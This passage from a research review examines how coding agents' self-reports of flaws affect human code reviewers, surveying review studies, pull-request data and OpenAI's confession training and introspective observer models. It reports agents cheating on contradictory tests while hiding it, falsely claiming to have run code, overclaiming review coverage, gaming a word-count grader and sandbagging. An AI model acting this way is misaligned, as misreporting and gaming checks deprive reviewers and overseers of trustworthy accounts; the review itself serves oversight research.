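In the studies so far, people read comments about code that someone else had written. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested something closer to an AI disclosing its own errors. They gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short programs, all containing errors, by Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time. The programmers had ten minutes to fix each program.

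Each programmer worked on one program without highlights and one with each of two kinds of highlights. The first kind marked tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates, that Codex had given a low probability. A low probability can indicate a mistake, but it can also mean that several variable names would have worked equally well. The second kind marked tokens that programmers were likely to edit, which the researchers identified by asking nine other programmers to fix the same programs and recording what they changed.

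| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens highlighted | Likely edits highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Minutes per program | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | none highlighted | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

People worked significantly faster with the likely edits highlighted than with the low-probability tokens highlighted. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant.

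The percentages in the last row cover different sets of tokens, so the gap between them may not mean that good highlights lead programmers to scrutinize unmarked code less. Programmers left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged when the likely edits were highlighted, and 79.3% when nothing was, a difference that Vasconcelos and colleagues found highly significant. Without highlights, the "other tokens" include the ones that people were most likely to edit, and programmers left only 53.5% of those unchanged.

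The published figures allow a fairer comparison. They imply that the likely-edit highlights covered about 23% of the tokens. For the overall figure without highlights to be 79.3%, programmers must have left about 87% of the remaining tokens unchanged, almost exactly the same as with highlights. The highlights therefore led people to change more of the marked code and apparently made no difference to how much unmarked code they changed. (The calculation is approximate, because the mix of programs varied slightly between conditions.)

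Programmers mostly ignored the highlights on low-probability tokens. They left 73.9% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 76.8% of the same tokens without highlights. One participant said there were so many highlights that they became "noise". Marks that rarely match a real problem seem to have little effect on how programmers treat either the marked code or the rest.

The study offers only one small check of whether programmers missed errors, since the number of edits doesn't show this. One program converted numbers to base 7 and wrongly added a zero to every result. The likely-edit highlight marked that zero, and deleting it was enough to pass all the tests. But the program still failed on one unusual input that neither the highlight nor the tests covered. Three of the nine programmers who saw this highlight left that fault in, as did three of the ten who saw low-probability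 highlights and two of the eleven who saw none.

These groups of three, three and two people are too small to settle much. The three who saw the likely-edit highlight submitted their code sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average compared with 7.53 for the two without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of overreliance but call the evidence inconclusive. Still, the case illustrates how a correct disclosure could mislead, because the highlight marked a real error, the obvious repair worked, and once the tests passed, people had no reason to keep looking.

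The conditions differ from those of code review. Participants were trying to make programs work, and failing tests showed them that they had not finished, whereas an undisclosed flaw often causes no test to fail. Most ran out of time when they had no highlights or poor ones, so they may have had little chance to examine code beyond the obvious errors. The likely-edit highlights were also unusually good because other people had already fixed the same programs. An agent would have to identify its mistakes without those fixes.

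### Notes by the author of a change

The oldest evidence concerns human authors who annotated their own code for reviewers. In a study that ended in May 2006, SmartBear, which sells code-review software, examined 2,500 reviews by 50 developers of a conferencing product at Cisco. SmartBear's summary in AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reports that in about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes for the reviewers before they began. Reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes.

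SmartBear considered two explanations. Authors who explain a change have to reread it, so they may find and fix faults before anyone else sees them. Or their notes may lull reviewers into checking only what the author describes. If a note says that a line calls a certain function, the reviewer might confirm that it does without asking whether the program should call that function.

The company sampled 300 annotated reviews and found many cases of reviewers disputing the notes or discussing other parts of the code. It concluded that the programmers had fixed the faults before review. Those cases show that some reviewers were still thinking for themselves, but they don't show that reviewers found as many faults as they would have without the notes.

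Conley (2009) found the other explanation more convincing in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post about SmartBear's longer account. In his experience, he was less inclined to disagree with a change when its author offered a sound explanation. He wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the lines that authors had annotated, but SmartBear had not published that figure.

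According to the longer account, as Conley quotes it, annotated changes never had more than 30 defects per thousand lines and most often had none. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of a sample of all reviews, so having none was common. The low maximum is more striking, because reviewers found up to 130 per thousand lines in other reviews.

The main explanation may instead be selection bias. Developers chose whether to write notes, and careful developers may both write more notes and make fewer mistakes. The blog post *Research Proposal #1* (Conley, 2010) raised this objection and proposed an experiment to get around it. Developers would all review the same change with planted bugs, but only some would see the author's notes. Because both groups would face the same bugs, neither careful authors nor early repairs could explain a difference between them.

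Teams that use coding agents could easily run into the same difficulty that arose at Cisco. Reviewers may find fewer flaws because an agent that has to report on its work checks it more carefully and leaves fewer to find, or because the report makes them less vigilant. A count of flaws found in review can't distinguish these explanations, but planting known flaws or recording the bugs that surface later could.

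The notes at Cisco also differed from error disclosures because authors mostly used them to explain or defend their work. Conley searched public reviews from several open-source projects and did find authors admitting to a bug or asking for advice on something they were unsure about. An admission gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the code, so it should be less likely than a defence to make the reviewer complacent. But an agent's description usually contains both, with perhaps one sentence about a flaw and several paragraphs about what the change does and why it works.

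### Warnings from static analysis

Programmers have long had static analysis tools, which examine code without running it and warn about some likely faults but miss others. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers to learn why these tools were so little used. They report that all 20 considered the tools beneficial, but that false alarms and the way the tools presented their warnings put people off. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) reviews the research on why people still avoid the security versions of these tools.

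A report of no flaws can also be misleading. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites 2024 research by Charoenwet and colleagues, which found that static analysis tools detect certain vulnerabilities but do poorly on faults that depend on context. The missing permission check in the invoice example is probably such a fault, because the code that fetches an invoice is valid and looks wrong only to someone who knows that each invoice belongs to one customer.

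Human reviewers may not make up for this gap. *SecureReviewer* also cites an analysis of 430,000 review comments from open-source projects, in which less than 1% of the discussion was about security defects, perhaps partly because most changes have none. But a reviewer who rarely thinks about security is less likely to notice that a tool or an agent has left security out.

These studies examine why developers avoid the tools and what the tools miss. They do not measure how carefully developers read code that has produced no warnings. Interviews about ignored warnings don't show this either, because a developer may dismiss most warnings and still feel reassured when there are none. A developer might also distrust the absence of warnings, as in the alarm experiment, where frequent false alarms seemed to make people doubt that no alarm meant no problem.

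Research on the tools themselves is much easier to find. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) selected 246 papers on static analysis for security and recorded details such as their techniques and how researchers evaluated them. Better tools would miss fewer vulnerabilities, but a team would still need to know whether its reviewers were looking for those the tools missed.

### Studies of AI-written code and agents' reports

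Several studies from 2026 contain parts of the missing experiment. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 participants as they reviewed code, some of it labeled as written by a language model and some unlabeled. This design let the researchers test how beliefs about who wrote the code affect a review. But such a label doesn't single out a flaw, so it gives the reader no reason to regard any line as safe.

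*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) varied the structure of coding agents' reports, but language models did all 192 reviews. The reviewing models were from the same family as the agents, so they may have had similar preferences. The researchers scored the reviews but did not measure how long a person would need to check the work. They say the most important next step is to repeat the study with human reviewers.

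Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, also used language models as reviewers, asking them to judge whether coding agents' patches solved their intended problems. When the reviewers received structured evidence that nobody had checked, they caught more defective patches but also rejected more sound ones, so they became more likely to reject patches without clearly getting better at telling good code from bad.

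Results from running the official tests were much more useful. With them, five of the six reviewing models improved on both measures in a set of 122 new cases, and two classified every case correctly. This supports giving evidence more weight than an agent's description of its own work, at least when the reviewer is another model. A busy programmer may respond to a report very differently than a model would, because they have other changes waiting and may have had months of good experiences with the agent. Official tests are also rarely available for new work, and Guo and colleagues say the main bottleneck is producing equally reliable checks without them.

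## How carefully programmers check AI-written code today

Error disclosures can only make reviewers less vigilant if they were already checking the code. That baseline level of checking is hard to measure because reviewers' accounts of it don't closely match their recorded activity on GitHub.

### Working with an assistant

Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, compared programming with a human partner to programming with an AI. At Saarland University in Germany, 19 computer science students spent 45 minutes filling in missing functions in a small password manager. The researchers randomly assigned 12 of them to work in six pairs without AI, and the other seven to work alone with GitHub Copilot while thinking aloud.

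To study how knowledge passes between partners, the researchers counted "episodes", stretches of talk in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge. Human pairs averaged 35 episodes per session and Copilot users averaged 18. An episode ended in "assimilation" if the person showed that they understood the answer, and in "trust" if they accepted it without fully understanding it, with a remark such as "Fine with me". Episodes ended in trust more than twice as often with Copilot as with a human partner.

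In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, who led the team, attributed the reduced scepticism to "a certain degree of complacency". The team's paper gives a more cautious explanation, in which time limits, the lack of consequences for mistakes and the effort of checking may also have played a part.

Random assignment makes the comparison fairer, but with only 13 sessions, one or two unusual people could change the result. The statistical test compared individual episodes, which are not independent, since 126 of them came from just seven people. One person labelled the episodes, although four others checked a sample. The labels also depended on what people said aloud, and a student working alone, with no partner to explain an answer to, may understand a suggestion and move on without saying so. The team did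 not measure how many bugs each group missed.

Copilot at the time mostly completed code as people typed, unlike an agent that delivers a finished change, but one observation is still relevant to disclosure. Most of the Copilot users forgot the statement that saves changes to the database. In many cases, Copilot suggested it in one function, and participants then realised they needed it in every other function that changed the database. The null-value comment in Spadini and colleagues' experiment similarly reminded people to look for the same fault elsewhere.

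Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues that found a smaller effect on security, with people writing C with an assistant producing only about 10% more security bugs than people without one. Today's models write much better code than the assistants used in either experiment. But the finding about confidence is still a reason for caution with surveys, because the group that wrote less secure code was more confident in it.

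### Complex code and AI labels

People might also review code differently simply because they know an AI wrote it. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this with 385 participants. Each participant reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which would replace a snippet of code in response to a reviewer's comment. GitHub lets people accept such a revision with a single action.

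The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. They also accounted for whether the revision was correct. They expected reviewers to rely more on mental shortcuts and on the suggested revision when the code was complex, and thought the label might also matter.

Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. Rahman and colleagues describe two smaller laboratory studies in which labels did matter. In one, 28 students checked code more in some respects when they knew it came from a language model. In the other, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept pull requests labelled as machine-generated. But the larger experiment doesn't support the idea that programmers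 automatically check code less carefully when they see an AI's name on it.

A proposed revision is similar to the repair an agent might offer for a flaw it has disclosed. If the date function in the invoice example is complicated, the reviewer is more likely to accept a faulty repair. The experiment measured decisions about proposed revisions, so it can't show how carefully people read code with no proposed revision.

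### How often people review agents' pull requests

Only about 16% of the agents' open-source pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* had a visible human reviewer. That figure alone may be a misleading measure of how often people review agents' work, because the result changes when the comparison covers only repositories that received pull requests from both agents and humans.

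| Pull requests in the same repositories | Written by agents | Written by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| A visible human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only human reviewers (share of reviewed requests) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that instruct an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

Humans took part in review equally often whether a person or an AI had written the code. Much of the apparent neglect of AI-written code therefore reflects how little human review these projects record in general, or which projects use agents most.

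However, humans commented differently on agents' pull requests. About a quarter of their comments told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing check. Without those comments and automated commands, the published counts imply about 1.4 human comments for each agent-written request that a human reviewed, compared with 2.4 for each human-written one. The lower figure could mean less scrutiny, but an instruction to fix something may follow a careful reading, and some of the remaining comments are as slight as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

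*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 6,819 pull requests by AI agents that maintainers had merged by August 2025. Only 1,501 of them (22%) had any review comments, and some of those comments came from bots. Developers accepted about 74% of the requests without changing the agent's code. Occasional contributors, who may know a project less well, were more likely than its core developers to merge agents' work without running the project's automated checks.

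These records mostly end in the summer of 2025, when agents were new to many projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked other repositories for longer. In those, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to close to the rate for human-written ones (about 14%) by early 2026. If the same is true more widely, many reviewers now do some checking that disclosure could reduce.

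The reviewer is often the person who asked for the code. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' pull requests receive more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. Knowing the task helps the developer review the code, but they may also overlook the same problems as the agent. For example, someone who asked for invoice downloads without thinking about permissions is not well placed to notice that the agent's code ignores them.

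### Why a short review is not proof of complacency

The amount of review varies greatly between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found review records for 5.4% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex and 51.2% of those by GitHub Copilot. In those records, Copilot's requests averaged 3.6 human reviews, while Codex's and Devin's typically got one or two quick reviews. Claude Code's requests waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours versus one to four hours for the others. They were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines versus fewer than 100 for every other agent.

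Kraishan found that projects reverted Codex's changes, meaning they undid them after merging, less often than other agents' changes. If thin review were letting many faults through, Codex's changes should have caused the most trouble after merging.

| Author of the merged change | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Humans | 11.5% |
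| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Reviewers may have spent little time on Codex's changes because the changes were simple and usually right. Developers may also have checked them in ways that left no record. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI-generated code went through extra rounds of review. If those rounds reflect closer reading, they are also evidence against general complacency.

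However, reverts are a weak test of whether the review was good enough. Developers choose which agent gets which task, so Codex may have had easier work. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages on later changes, which misses faulty code that someone rewrote without saying so. Most importantly, a project only reverts a change when somebody notices a problem. A missing permission check causes no visible trouble until someone exploits it, which could easily take more than 90 days. Kraishan also searched the added code for insecure patterns and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of humans', but pattern matching would miss this kind of fault too.

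Therefore, neither the low revert rate for Codex nor the missing review records show whether its reviewers were vigilant. The low revert rate does make it harder to argue that reviewers were generally careless.

### Regular reviewers approve more over time

Stronger evidence for falling vigilance comes from following the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, over about seven months in 2025. The overall share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between each person's first tenth and last tenth of reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews, and line-specific comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

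Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, been working through a growing backlog, or become habituated and started approving by reflex. The team favours habituation under a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

A reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it, so approvals and comments would move in opposite directions even if people read the code just as closely. This weakens that argument. The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that requests sat in a queue and that reviewers spent less time inspecting them, but the records don't include reading time.

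The researchers also had no measure of code quality, and they accept that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Approval tracked a reviewer's experience much more closely than it tracked the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But each person's later reviews are also their more experienced ones, so the two are hard to separate over a few months. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient about everything. That fall is equally consistent with growing complacency about agents and with better agents.

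The rise also varied by tool, at 9.1 percentage points for Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, and only Copilot's was clearly different from zero. Codex and Cursor had too few regular reviewers for firm conclusions. Overall, 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for signs of habituation in the wording of review comments. This was difficult because the comments were short from the start, with a median of 11 words and about a quarter at five or fewer. Brief comments are evidently normal even among people who have just started reviewing agents' code.

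Agarwal and colleagues point out that their trend is the opposite of this one. Both trends could be real, since more pull requests might get a human review while each regular reviewer puts less effort into reviewing. None of these studies compared pull requests with and without error disclosures, so they can't show whether disclosure contributed to either trend. Several also use the same public dataset, AIDev, so their agreement on how rarely people leave reviews is weaker evidence than it would be from separate samples.

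### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe themselves as much stricter than the GitHub records suggest. In the questionnaire by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of the 239 practitioners said they initially trust an AI-authored pull request less than a human one. Of the practitioners, 52.7% reported high or very high initial trust in human work, compared with 15.5% for AI work.

Among practitioners who trusted an AI's pull request, 57.7% said the size of the change influenced them, and 57.5% said the expertise of the human who had prompted the AI did. Only 32.3% cited the reputation of the AI tool, so a reputation that an agent earned by disclosing its flaws might not influence most of them.

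Respondents also said they check AI-written code differently from human-written code. For complicated logic, 65.0% said they run or inspect the tests when the code is AI-written, compared with 52.1% when it is human-written, and 20.5% said they rewrite part of the code themselves, compared with 11.1%. While 52.6% sometimes simply trust a human author's reasoning, only 15.0% trust an AI's output because the tests pass. Respondents shifted effort between activities but did not report using more kinds of checks overall. Among eight activities ranked by time spent, reading the description fell from an average rank of 3.0 for human work to 4.0 for AI work, while running the code rose from 6.0 to 4.9.

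Agents usually disclose errors in that description. If reviewers do spend less time on it, they are less likely to be falsely reassured when it omits a flaw, but they may also miss the flaws it lists. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code", a rule that guards against misleading reports but also means discounting accurate warnings.

Rahman and colleagues asked what people do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in the time available. 19.4% said they typically block the change until someone resolves the uncertainty if a human wrote it, compared with 43.9% if an AI did. The share who would approve the change and document the doubt was 19.8% for human work and 5.5% for AI work.

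That question was about the reviewer's own uncertainty, so the answers don't show how people respond when an AI states a doubt. Many reviewers would probably take a disclosed doubt seriously if they couldn't resolve it. But a strict rule about uncertainty doesn't help when the reviewer feels none, as with the reviewer who never opened the file with the missing permission check.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* draws on the same questionnaire, so it is not separate confirmation. It adds that respondents are willing to spend time on AI-authored work if it has a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, and a person who answers questions and will look after the code. Its definition of a reviewable change includes incomplete changes that explain their purpose, limit their risk and make their uncertainty visible. An honest error disclosure would help a change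 meet that definition.

These answers probably overstate how careful the average reviewer is. Some invitations went to people who had already left review comments on well-known projects, and people who care about review are more likely to answer a long questionnaire about it. The stated distrust also contrasts with Yu and colleagues' finding that by June 2025 reviewers approved agents' pull requests about ten percentage points more often than human ones in the same repositories. The people and projects were different, and a reviewer can distrust a change, check it thoroughly and then approve it. But reviewers who report distrust in a survey can also skim changes when they are busy.

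Industry surveys are less flattering. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, of 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies conclude that human reviewers can't keep up.

In that survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code rather than every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Someone who understood only the intent of the invoice change would have correctly seen that customers could now download their own invoices, but could easily have missed that they could also download everyone else's. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly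 as human-written ones.

The survey also found that 68% of respondents think reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. This supports disclosure, since people who don't know where to look would benefit from being told. It also means they have little else to guide them when the agent flags nothing. About three-quarters said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, which is a measure of compliance. The published results don't show how often anyone checks code the tool didn't flag.

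A survey by Sonar, which sells code analysis software, suggests one reason incomplete understanding might be common. According to ITPro, 61% of the developers surveyed agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said reviewing AI-written code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. Knowing this might make people more careful, or make them give up sooner when they have a lot to review.

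### What a low starting level means for disclosure

Some people evidently check AI-written code closely and others barely check it, so disclosure is likely to affect them differently. Suppose again that the code has 100 flaws and the agent discloses 30 of them, and that the reviewer is equally good at finding flaws of any kind.

| Flaws the reviewer finds without a report | Change in flaws found if vigilance stays the same | Change if the reviewer stops searching | Flaws left if vigilance stays the same |
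|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +12 | −30 | 28 |
| 30 | +21 | 0 | 49 |
| 10 | +27 | +20 | 63 |

The careful reviewer in the top row gains the least from the report and has the most to lose. The careless reviewer in the bottom row can't end up worse off in this respect, because even if they stop searching, the report gives them more flaws than they would have found alone. Disclosure is therefore more valuable when reviewers check less, and for some changes it may be the only way a person learns of a flaw.

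But the careless reviewer still lets through 63 flaws, more than twice as many as the careful one. If most reviewers are like this, an undisclosed flaw is more dangerous, because nobody is likely to catch it later. A team whose reviewers went from finding 10 flaws to finding 37 could reasonably conclude that disclosure was working, even though most of the flaws still went live. If the team then felt safe enough to drop a second reviewer or merge more changes unread, the remaining flaws would get even less scrutiny.

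The top row also seems to deserve attention, because many practitioners say they are strict with AI-written code, and by early 2026 most of the merged agent pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied had some human review. A loss of vigilance matters most in projects where careful reviewers check code that handles payments or personal data, even if such reviewers are a minority. Disclosure could improve review on average but worsen it in these projects.

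The gain in the bottom row also depends on somebody reading the agent's description of its code. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. If nobody reads the description before the code goes live, disclosing a missing permission check won't stop strangers from opening the invoices.

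## Oversight designs that use an AI's own reports

Developers can try to make agents' reports more complete, or they can organise review so that omissions matter less. OpenAI has tried the first approach by training a model to confess.

### How OpenAI trains confessions

Smyth and colleagues suspect that ordinary training may reward a model for hiding its failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

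The model first answers the user's request, and a grader rewards the answer in the usual way. A system message then prompts the model to write a confession, which is a report on that answer. In it, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps its reward for the answer and gets a further reward for admitting that it cheated.

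A model might learn to fool the confession grader too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the task grader with a fake solution, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In its confession, the model could deny cheating, again with a 50% chance of success, or point to the line where it cheated. If the confession grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing has the higher expected reward.

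OpenAI tested this argument with a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of a set length, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures. The same grader also scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all of its failures in them.

### What the 4.4% figure means

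OpenAI reports an average "false negative" rate of 4.4% across tests that it designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the share of all cases in which the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess. The chance that the model fails to confess once it has misbehaved is 4.4% divided by the share of cases in which it misbehaved.

The table shows what the same 4.4% would mean for four hypothetical rates of misbehaviour, assuming the model never confesses to something it didn't do.

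| Cases in which the model misbehaves | Chance of no confession after misbehaviour | Chance of misbehaviour when there is no confession |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 8% |
| 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 10% | 44% | 5% |
| 5% | 88% | 4% |

The absence of a confession lowers the chance of misbehaviour from 50% to 8% in the top row, but only from 5% to 4% in the bottom row. OpenAI's tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so their results are probably closer to the top row. But the tests covered broken instructions, cheating and invented facts, so they don't show what share of flaws a model would confess in its own code.

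OpenAI also found that almost all failed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore mainly gets a model to report a larger share of the flaws it notices. It may also help the model notice a few more, since going through the instructions means rechecking the work, but it can't be relied on to do so.

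In the invoice example, a confession would help if the agent had noticed the missing permission check and left it out of its description. If the agent had never considered permissions, its list of objectives would not include them, and it could truthfully mark every item as done. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about, but not to problems nobody knew to ask about.

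Ignorance explains far fewer of the omissions in agents' ordinary reports. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so no correct solution could pass them all. Two Claude models never cheated. Models from the GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek families cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of episodes. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes, but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27%. Confessions could help a lot with omissions of this kind. Clearer instructions could too, because the agents stopped cheating altogether when a sentence in the task gave the specification priority over the tests.

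### Whether the training makes models more honest

The training may have improved confessions by teaching the model to write more thorough reports, rather than by making it more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before the training, and OpenAI found no deliberate omissions among its failures then either. In the word-counting experiment, the model learned to cheat and still confessed, but there was no matching run without confession training, so nobody knows whether it would have confessed anyway.

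Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Afterward, when the model had misbehaved, it was more likely to say it had failed a specific objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, but most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why.

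A more thorough report helps the reviewer, whatever caused the thoroughness. The cause matters more when a model has a strong reason to hide something, because thoroughness learned on innocent mistakes may not carry over. Other experiments on self-reporting suggest that training makes models more honest only if it includes situations where they would otherwise have lied.

### Checking a model's answers about itself

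*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes another approach, which rewards a model for answers about itself that researchers can check against its behaviour. The researchers added an "observer" role to the openly available model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer runs on the same network as the assistant that talks to the user, but answers questions about the assistant in the third person.

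In one exercise, the observer reads a user's request and predicts something about the assistant's reply. The researchers find the right answer by sampling five replies. In another, they tell the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer must explain the assistant's behaviour without seeing the instruction. A later stage rewards the observer for predicting how changing the request would affect the reply. Extra training throughout keeps the assistant's behaviour close to what it was.

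The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect misbehaviour that its training had not covered, including lies, flattery and cheating on coding tasks. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
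| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant directly | 0.776 |

In one transcript, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run the code. Two larger models trained on the same questions scored below 0.7, which suggests that sharing the assistant's network gives the observer useful information.

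A reviewer could trust the answer to "did you run the tests?" more if it came from such an observer. But the training rewards the observer for knowing what the assistant does, and the observer may have nothing to detect when the assistant writes faulty code in good faith. The evidence comes from one model, and the test for cheating on coding tasks had only 40 items. When the observer reasoned before answering, its average fell to 0.823, about the same as an outside model reading the transcript.

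The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. Training a model to report honestly may also change how it does its main work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by keeping an honest reviewing persona in a separate add-on that is inactive while the main model works.

### Acting on admissions but ignoring silence

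Even with better training, agents will leave some flaws out of their reports. A team can allow for this by following the rule described earlier. Reviewers check every flaw the agent reports, and they decide how closely to read the rest of the code based on its risks, without treating a lack of reported flaws as evidence that it is sound.

The rule fits what agents do, since they seldom report imaginary flaws but leave out many real ones, possibly including the worst. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models an optional way to report their own misbehaviour. On average, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it and none of the most severe. These cases involved maths, science and personal advice, so the rates may not apply to code, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent would report even serious misbehaviour.

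Ignoring an agent's silence wastes review effort when the agent reports its flaws reliably. If an agent discloses nine-tenths of its flaws and reports none in a change, the chance that the change has a flaw can fall from 30% to about 4%, but a team that ignored the silence would review it as if the chance were still 30%.

Reviewers may also be unable to follow a rule against treating an agent's silence as a sign that code is fine. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions don't prevent automation bias, and a reviewer with five more changes waiting has an incentive to skim whatever the report doesn't flag. Changing the order of work, as Tufano and colleagues recommend, may be more effective. The review tool could hide the agent's report until the reviewer has read the riskiest files, so that the report's omissions can't influence that reading. But the reviewer would lose the report's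 help in deciding where to start, and the developers at WirelessCar generally preferred to see an AI's review first.

### Coverage statements

A team can have the agent report more in a coverage statement, which lists what it checked and what it did not, instead of asking reviewers to ignore the agent's silence. For the invoice change, the agent might write that it had downloaded invoices from the owner's account but had not tried to open them from any other account. The reviewer would then know that the permissions were untested. The list of objectives in a confession is similar, although it covers instructions rather than tests and files.

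The case for coverage statements is indirect. In the headline experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, false headlines no longer benefited from lacking a warning once some true headlines also had labels. Coding agents are also much better at recalling what they did than at judging whether the result is correct, so they can usually provide what a coverage statement requires.

But agents also make false claims about coverage. On OverclaimBench, they claimed to have covered everything in more than half of the reviews in which they had skipped a file. The team's software should therefore compile as much of the statement as it can from the session log, including which files the agent opened and whether the tests ran on the final version. The log can't show whether the agent understood a file, and cases that nobody considered will be missing from both the log and the agent's own account. A short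 list of questions written by the team can help catch those cases. If the agent has to answer "can one customer see another's records?" for every change that touches customer data, the statement will cover permissions even if the agent would not have considered them otherwise.

A more serious objection is that "checked" may reassure people more than silence does. In the German breast-screening study, radiologists seemed to find fewer cancers in examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Wording could reduce this risk. Reviewers can repeat a test described as "I tried to open customer A's invoice from customer B's account and got an error", but they have to take "permissions are secure" on trust. The items the agent did not check should come first, because reviewers will skim a long list. It is still a guess that people would look harder at those items, since none of the code-review experiments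 described earlier tested a coverage statement.

### Random full reviews

A team can find out what its agent's reports omit by fully reviewing a random sample of changes. Reviewers should finish each review before seeing the agent's report.

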